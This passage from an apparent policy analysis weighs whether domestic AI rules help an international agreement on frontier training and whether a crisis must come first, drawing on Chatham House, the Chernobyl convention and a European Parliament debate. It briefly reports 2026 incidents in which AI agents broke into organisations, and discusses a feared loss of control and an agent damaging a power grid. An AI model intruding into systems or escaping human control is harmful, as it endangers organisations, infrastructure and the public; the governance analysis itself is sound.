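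The argument that domestic rules hinder an international agreement is partly that they reduce goodwill. Leicht's warning about an American backlash against European rules applies here too, since the EU would be asking the United States for a treaty while investigating American companies. Within Europe, disputes over domestic rules do not seem to have weakened support for an agreement. When the European Parliament debated the subject on 22 October, members disagreed about domestic regulation but broadly supported cooperation with the United States and China, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

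Domestic rules may also become a substitute for an international agreement. Asked in September whether Canada was leading international efforts, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots. Chatham House similarly argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it could regulate them itself. Strict American regulation would be a good substitute for other countries, but a Canadian chatbot law would not, because it would not limit frontier development abroad.

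Rules on market access and verification therefore seem more likely than halts or product bans to lead to an agreement. There is little evidence that any of these measures would do so, since no binding international limit on frontier training exists yet.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that gradual steps will be enough. In their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when governments have more to lose by doing nothing than by cooperating. They advise preparing for a crisis, though they do not want one, so that governments have workable plans when attention is highest. For example, they suggest that the UN's technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without a treaty.

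The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident supports this view. The accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to warn each other of such accidents. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations. But the convention did not limit how many reactors a country could build, and a limit on frontier training would demand much more of states than a duty to warn.

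In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into organisations in several countries, and governments responded with joint statements, a planned channel for alerts and a proposal for a board. This fits the idea that only a much larger shock would produce binding limits. But most of these talks are only a few months old, so agreement could also be coming slowly without one.

Scher and colleagues think governments must act before anyone trains a system capable of a catastrophe, and they give a strong reason: people might not recover from the first serious loss of control. Each year of delay also puts more chips in more places, which makes them harder to find. After a cyberattack or an engineered disease, survivors could still negotiate, but agreement could be harder if one country blamed another.

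Domestic rules could matter a great deal in the first days of such a crisis. If governments already required developers to report incidents and keep test records, they could establish what had happened before each side became more suspicious of the other. A delay like the one after the Medicare breach would be dangerous if an AI agent from the United States or China damaged a power grid in the other country.
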